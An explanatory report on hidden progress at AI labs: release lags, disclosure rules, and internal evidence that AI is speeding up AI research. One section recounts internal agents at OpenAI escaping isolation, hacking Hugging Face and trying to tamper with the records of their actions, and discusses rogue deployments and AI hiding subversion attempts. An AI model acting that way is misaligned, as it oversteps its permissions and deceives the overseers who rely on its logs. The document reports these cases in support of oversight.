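These lags are measured from different points, because companies rarely announce when they first have a capability. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck counts about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining in August 2022 to its release. OpenAI gave the training date when it released the model, and said it had spent the months in between testing and adjusting it. A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues whatever text it receives, so in August OpenAI did not yet have anything as useful as the GPT-4 it later sold.

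The ten-month figure for o1 is even less exact. Buck counts from November 2023, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of primary-school pupils. o1 was far better than that, so OpenAI probably spent much of the ten months developing the method rather than holding back a finished model. Secrecy also played a part, though Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew the method, so it may not have realised how large its lead was.

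OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few weeks later but would not release the olympiad model for months. People tracking AI knew almost at once how good the model was at contest mathematics, but they could not test it on anything else.

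Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most exact dates. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before, and made it available internally on 24 February. It announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, largely because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An accidental data leak had already revealed the model to the public nine days before the announcement, according to alexcloudstar's *Claude Mythos* (2026).

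Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but by 17 June *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as the most capable closed model. If Fable 5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview, the public waited less than four months for that level of capability. Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

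In the latest case, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge published millions of lines of computer-checkable code with it. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear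 unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), this work also used an unreleased research version.

We know about all these cases because a company chose to publicise them or someone leaked them. Companies have many other models that outsiders never hear about. In July 2025, for example, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, as Delaney and Acharya describe. Most of those may have been minor variants, but a list of known lags leaves out any strong model that hasn't been made public.

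### From a lag to a hidden lead

A lag of seven months could hide a small advantage or a very large one, depending on how fast capability was rising at the time:

capability gain = lag × pace

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the lag divided by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that outsiders haven't seen. The best internal model's time horizon is then longer than the best public model's by a factor of

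2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the lag before release is seven months, as it was for GPT-4, and time horizons double every seven months, as METR first measured, the unreleased system's time horizon is twice as long as the public one's. If the lag is ten months, as it was for o1, and the doubling time is four months, close to the rate since 2023, it is about 5.7 times as long (2 to the power of 2.5).

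| Release lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

A constant lag therefore produces a larger gap between unreleased and public systems as progress speeds up. Doubling the pace squares the factor between them, so 5.7 becomes 32. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If growth in time horizons sped up as much, a lag that meant a factor of two in autumn 2025 would have meant a factor of four by autumn 2026.

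Results on the Epoch Capabilities Index are similar. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and eight points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year for reasoning models, the frontier would have taken almost seven months to gain eight points. A four-month release lag in 2026 may therefore have left the public as far behind as a seven-month lag did before, although this estimate is rough because the average covers only a few months and a few models.

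The formula also treats progress as smooth, but models arrive in steps. Insiders' advantage is greatest just before a release and almost disappears just after it. A company that releases a model every six months, and uses each one internally for two months first, has a better model than its public one for only a third of the year. But when a model is an unusually large advance, the average pace understates the hidden lead. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend.

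A changing lag is a more serious problem for detecting takeoff because it also distorts the measured pace of progress. METR's trend uses models' release dates, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. If the lag shrinks from seven months to two over two years, the public sees 29 months of progress in 24 months, so progress looks about 20% faster than it is.

A growing lag has the opposite effect. Suppose progress inside a company speeds up by 25% at the start of a year, while its lag grows from two months to four by the year's end. By the end of December, the public has the capabilities the company had at the end of August. Those eight months produced as much progress as ten months at the old pace. The public also gained the two months of progress that were still unreleased at the start of January, so the public record would show 12 months of progress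 at the old pace and no acceleration that year.

### Whether the gap will widen

Buck thinks that insiders currently learn little that outsiders don't learn soon afterwards. Buck estimates that someone who works on AI safety and has good contacts would gain about as much from joining an AI company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck also asked staff at AI companies, and their median answer was similar. The gap is short mainly because of competition. OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because nobody else had anything close, but a company that waited that long now would lose customers to its rivals.

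Besides model capabilities, the estimate covers knowledge of how companies train models to behave safely, which Buck considers more important. Employees learn mostly about their own company, and only part of what its leaders know. They can also misjudge what they have, as when the public reaction to ChatGPT surprised OpenAI's own staff. The 2.5-month estimate would be too low for most outsiders, because Buck regularly talks to researchers at the frontier companies and hears rumours that a government official or journalist might not.

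*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) offers some support for the argument from competition. The average gap between frontier releases across the major companies fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. But frequent releases don't require short lags, since a company could launch a slightly better product every month while withholding its best model.

Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep more of their systems private. A company that sells a model that can speed up AI research gives its rivals the same help. When they wrote in August 2025, Google already had a coding assistant for its own engineers, trained on its private code. As models get better at research, keeping them private becomes more valuable, so the gap between internal and public systems could widen, and companies might never release some important systems.

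This incentive would be stronger the more a model speeds up research. If a new model speeds up research by 10%, keeping it from rivals for three months deprives them of about nine days of progress, which is too little to justify three months of lost sales. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same delay deprives them of three months of progress, which might be worth far more than the sales. But withholding a model works only if rivals have nothing as good, so if three companies have equally strong models, none of them gains much by refusing to sell.

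Buck agrees that a company that was solidly ahead, perhaps because AI was speeding up its research, would feel less pressure to release its systems, so outsiders would know least when they most needed to know. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra has the same worry and points to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the leading company keeps its most advanced systems secret. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, which depends on whether one company pulls well ahead of the others.

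Safety concerns could widen the gap between unreleased and public models even if no company has a large lead. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and were struggling to make these models safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

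The people Mills spoke to were anonymous, many of them wanted their employers to be more careful, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. The mathematical results do confirm that unreleased models had done things no public model was known to have done. But part of that difference may be due to computing power, because a company can let a research model work on one famous problem for as long as it likes but doesn't have enough chips to give every customer that much.

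A release also no longer means that the public has everything the company has. For example, Anthropic limits what Claude Fable 5 will do for outside AI developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal systems change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can't do any of these on the company's servers, so the gap in what the systems can do for AI research can remain after launch.

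On balance, the evidence from late 2026 suggests that the capability gap between unreleased and public systems is widening, although competition shortened release lags in the period between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. The reported cause is mainly concern about safety, whereas Delaney and Acharya predicted that companies would hold back models to deny rivals research tools. Outsiders could not tell these two motives apart, and a company that held back a model to stay ahead could say it was doing so for safety.

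### Risks that begin before release

A longer lag before public release may reduce the danger from customers, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a model just before release is too late for several other kinds of harm. Thieves could steal the model as soon as training ends, even if nobody uses it. Employees could misuse it, and an AI agent working inside the company could pursue its own goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

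An incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed that this concern was justified. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the cyber skills of roughly 1,200 internal agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible.

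For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

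METR acknowledges that secrecy has some security benefits. A thief may not look for a model that nobody has heard of. Delaney and Acharya add that a delay gives defenders time if the company lets security firms use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. But the defenders have to know about the model, so a delay helps only if the company tells at least some outsiders.

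### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. The table covers the measures from which outsiders would learn most about hidden progress.

| What a company would report | What it could show | How it could mislead | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
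| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research | Low |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Some gains come from larger training runs | Low to moderate |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Whether AI is useful in practice | People misjudge their own productivity | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Company priorities also change | Low to moderate |
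| How the company divides its compute | Growth in AI labour inside the company | More efficient models need less compute | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Machines replacing staff | A larger training run has the same effect | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | How much authority AI has | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight the company needs | AI may hide some attempts | Moderate to high |

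The measures work better together than alone. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, making compute 80% of the total. If it doubles its spending on compute, the share rises to 89%. The extra $8 billion might pay for AI agents that do researchers' work or for one bigger training run, and figures on how the company divides its compute would show which.

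Most of these measures record automation that has already happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They might also change little when progress speeds up most. Suppose the steps of a research project are done one after another, and AI does 90% of the work almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the limit rises to 20 times, but the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%.

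Cotra's simpler proposal, reported by Mogensen and Stockton, is that companies should publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Companies usually publish scores when they launch a product, so they decide when the public learns about a new capability. With scheduled reports, outsiders could calculate the release lag directly. If a company's best score on some test first passed 60% in its March report, and a public model reached 60% at the end of August, the lag would be between five and eight months.

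Cotra also wants to know how much work AI does without people. Companies often announce what percentage of their code AI writes, but a person may still check all of it. Cotra would rather see the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, and how much higher-level decision-making companies have given to AI. These figures would be better evidence than benchmark scores of whether a feedback loop had started, though benchmark scores would better measure what the hidden models can do.

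In a September 2026 paper about an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues call on governments to obtain this kind of information urgently. They argue that AI companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing, because the companies use the relevant systems internally first. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

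Some of the data would help predict an intelligence explosion, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Other data would help detect one that had begun, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms improve. Companies would also report how they decide to widen internal use of a model, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. The paper proposes the strongest requirements for companies at the frontier of automated AI research, or above a set level of capability. For those companies, governments could go further and require outside evaluation before internal use, or place auditors inside the company, as American regulators do with nuclear power stations.

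### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, both explicitly mention internal use. The EU's AI Act is less clear, but its code of practice for general-purpose models fills in some details. Kwon and Casper compared the three.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
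| Internal use | Explicitly in scope | Explicitly in scope, within New York | Probably in scope, with an exemption for research |
| Regular reports | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Detailed report once a model is on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout the model's life |

The quarterly summaries come closest to what Cotra wants, but they are confidential and don't have to include the test results behind them. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services. Neither state defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company, or which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reports. An internal system may change every few days without getting a new version number, so it can be hard to tell when a new model begins. California protects some employees who report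 dangers, but New York does not. New York requires developers to register, so officials at least know whom to ask, but developers don't have to register each internal system.

Under the EU's AI Act, duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes two ways the law could still apply to an internal model. The company might build the model into an AI system that it uses itself, or courts might interpret "placing on the market" to include making a model available for the provider's own business. However, the Act excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model doing AI research, although this is the use that matters most for takeoff.

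Quarterly summaries might give officials little warning even if a company fully complied. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a summary could easily have reached officials after the announcement. With a ten-month lag like o1's, officials would receive at least three summaries before release. The summaries are therefore more useful for models that companies keep private for longer. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still judged that existing rules either covered internal AI research inadequately or did not specify what companies should measure.

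### Objections to disclosure

Companies' most obvious objection is that reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's October assessment, saying that the information could speed up other developers. The objection is stronger for detailed compute data than for benchmark scores. A breakdown of compute would show rivals which research a company is prioritizing. A benchmark score shows that a capability is possible, which can encourage rivals to look for the method, but it doesn't show them how to achieve it. Cotra's quarterly scores would therefore reveal relatively little that rivals could use.

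No company wants to be the first to disclose, because it would face the competitive and regulatory consequences alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, describes this as a collective action problem and suggests industry-wide commitments or agreements reached with government help. Otherwise, RAND warns, outsiders would have to infer automation from indirect signals, which would be far less reliable.

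Cotra doubts that publishing only an industry average would protect individual companies, because there are so few at the frontier that people could guess whose figures were whose. With four companies, each could subtract its own number and work out the average of its three rivals. An average could also hide what matters most for takeoff. If three companies had sped up their research by 10% and the fourth had doubled its speed, the average speed-up would be about 33%, and readers couldn't tell that one company had doubled its speed.

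Governments could instead collect the figures and keep them confidential, as central banks do with information about banks. Chan and colleagues favour this for the more sensitive measures. Cotra prefers publication, because nobody yet knows which indicators matter and open scientific debate would help to identify them. A small agency might struggle to interpret the evidence in time or to persuade anyone else to act on it. Cotra asks how governments could have contained Covid-19 if they alone had seen the data on its spread. The two approaches could be combined, with companies publishing benchmark scores but giving details of their compute only to officials.

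Companies could also game the reports. A company that feared regulation might understate how much research it had automated. One that wanted to attract investors might exaggerate, or choose the benchmarks on which its models did best. A rule that required a company to report only its highest score would give it a reason not to test its best model. Regulators could prevent this by requiring an outside body to test every model in wide internal use, with questions the company had not seen.

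Such a body would need more independence than voluntary arrangements have given evaluators. Any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without the public finding out, until it approved its own material for publication. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It could publish its overall conclusions without their approval, a right that earlier agreements had not always given it. A legal right of access would stop companies from avoiding an assessment by withdrawing, though legislators would still have to decide how much the auditors could make public.

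## What do records from inside the companies show?

Until 2026, most of what outsiders knew about hidden progress came from leaks and product launches. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how AI was changing their own research, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data. These records cover the stage where takeoff would begin. But the companies decided what to release, and many of the figures measure how much work AI does rather than how much better the models become.

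### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. For the unreleased models, METR relied at least partly on scores from Anthropic's records.

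METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest would mean almost no acceleration, so the result depends on the method as well as on noise in the scores.

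The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures, which serve as the baseline, may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' scores would then overstate their real progress, and the estimate that includes them could be too low. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

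### Adding the unreleased models

METR's data offer a rare test of how much outsiders miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend, whereas the public models alone fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

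The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, and both figures lie inside METR's interval. The additional models mainly helped distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace, which takes time to show. Suppose a company normally gains 15 index points a year and has just released a model well above the trend. If the model was a one-off, the company will keep gaining 15 points a year, and if the pace has doubled, it will gain 30. After two months the predictions differ by only 2.5 points, which could easily be noise. After eight months they differ by ten. If the public gets each model six months late, it has only two months of data when the company has eight.

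Outsiders who followed the published scores would therefore have been roughly right about the speed of progress in 2026, but they would have learned late whether it would last. They also depended on Anthropic for the estimate of 1.7. Judging by the estimate of 1.4, someone using models from every developer would have had a weaker signal.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can also improve its models faster by using more computing power. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures, which outsiders can only estimate, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

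The 80% refers to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI's contribution, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. On this estimate, people and ordinary inputs produced more than half of the year's progress.

The timing makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to AI. METR's faster period begins in late 2025, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration then. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development work as late as February 2026. AI could have helped with human-led projects before then, but AI-led research is very unlikely to have started the acceleration. METR's 80% figure applies to the current speed-up, by which time Claude was doing much more.

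Ruling out training compute still leaves the compute used for experiments, which a company can increase without making its final training runs any larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to increase their compute to match. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

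software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Doubling software progress with a fixed amount of research compute would take about 3.5 times as much labour, because 3.5 to the power of 0.55 is about 2. If compute grows along with labour, doubling both doubles progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI labour. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

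The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made the researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the whole gain. The distinction still matters for future progress, because AI labour can grow quickly when a better model arrives, while research compute depends on new data centres or on taking chips away from customers. The more the acceleration depended on additional chips, the harder it will be for Anthropic to sustain it by improving its models alone.

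### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the key evidence behind them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the protected information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore learn that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but not which obstacles it considered or why it dismissed them.

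METR's case may be stronger with the redacted material than without it. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying this, and thinks the redactions were acceptable if they made an outside assessment possible. Naam calls them irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

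The assessment changed some people's minds. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's prior expectation slightly eases the concern that METR was biased toward the result it found.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

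That reading is reasonable but not certain. METR's central estimate is just below two, and its interval extends well to either side. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's finding covers well-specified tasks. Tadepalli's objection is also relevant because the policy excludes a speed-up that comes from compute or other inputs. On the other hand, Anthropic would meet the threshold if it merely expected progress to be twice as fast, and progress may have sped up further since METR collected its data.

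In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which didn't reveal how close to two its estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

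METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders who relied on the public statement would have believed that the company was clearly below that threshold, although its own estimate was too uncertain to show this.

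### How much work agents do at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published data on its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects. Until June, its AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using over $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage were using over $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day.

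These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours making an important discovery. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Success rates rose between January and July, but people were still directing much of the work.

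The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Researchers had much more compute than in 2025, so they could have run more experiments even without agents. In the same month, security restrictions sharply reduced work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The experiment count did not reflect this reduction, even though work on Astra probably mattered most for the company's frontier capability.

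Requests for technical help are a more modest but more persuasive measure. OpenAI researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for such help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers have little reason to ask for less help than they need, so agents were probably solving real problems. But fixing broken experiments is only one part of research, and these figures don't show how much time agents saved overall.

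OpenAI concluded that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably be slower than growth in its activity figures.

### Why code volume overstates progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that Claude's share was over 90% by September, and that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

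If the two multiples count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Nothing in METR's assessment suggests that progress sped up nearly that much. Anthropic describes the eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. Engineers also use Claude for work they would never have done otherwise, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. This work is useful but often less urgent than the work they used to choose.

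Even if every line were as valuable as before, faster coding would speed up only part of the process. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up 30% of the time needed to improve a model, making it eight times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.36. Making it 45 times as fast raises that factor only to 1.42, and even instant coding couldn't raise it above 1.43. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first eightfold gain.

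The bottleneck then moves to whatever people still do slowly. At Anthropic, it moved to code review. The company now has a Claude system check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Its staff also produce far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Compute is a further limit, because ideas that are easy to write down must still be tested on a shared supply of chips.

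Code volume can also understate progress. Once AI can handle a whole research project, it might get better results with less code or fewer experiments. The share of code that AI writes is already close to its maximum, so it would barely change if AI went from writing the code engineers ask for to deciding what to build.

### What staff believe about their own speed

Companies can try to measure the gain directly by asking employees. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Some respondents may not have considered the question carefully, and METR's research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them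 up.

On one straightforward interpretation, given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI assistance if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling research labour without adding compute would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast.

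An employee can honestly report a fourfold gain that doesn't have this effect. People tend to remember the afternoon when Claude did three days' work, and forget the hours they spent checking a plausible answer that turned out to be wrong. They may also judge by the tasks that AI does well, although these now take up less of their week. If coding becomes ten times as fast but meetings and decisions do not, a programmer can easily describe the whole job as several times faster.

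Anthropic had previously used staff opinions to argue almost the opposite. In its February 2026 risk report, it cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR added that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

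METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Its criticism applies whatever a survey finds. Staff are poor at estimating their own speed, and a company can ask them about full automation to reassure people or about productivity to impress them.

### Research led by Claude

AI choosing what to work on would be a better sign of a feedback loop. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This share is closer to what matters for takeoff than a count of lines of code, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a project is harder to define than writing a line of code. The estimate also includes projects that don't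 lead to a better model.

Anthropic has reported several narrower tests. In one, each new model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. They don't mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

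In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

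Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. But on 127 occasions when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview was therefore useful as a second opinion when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the results are poor evidence that it could have directed the research.

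### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

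| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI work | Over 90% of code contributions in September | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | Most production code |
| Role of people | Claude led 26% of research and development work in August | People intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
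| Pace of progress | About 1.9 times the earlier rate, by METR's estimate | Agents "meaningfully accelerating" research, by staff impressions | Steady |

All three companies used AI heavily, but only Anthropic had an outside estimate of a large acceleration. Google's record is a good reason not to treat a high share of AI-written code as proof of faster progress. If good ideas were becoming harder to find, AI could still have helped Google by keeping progress from slowing. Anthropic might also have used AI more effectively in research.

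Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Things may have changed since October, or he may have been describing AI's contribution, while the October report measured the overall pace. Without a newer figure for the index, the October report is better evidence about the pace, because it rests on a measured series and an interview is also a chance to promote the company's products.

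### Naam's critique of the benchmarks

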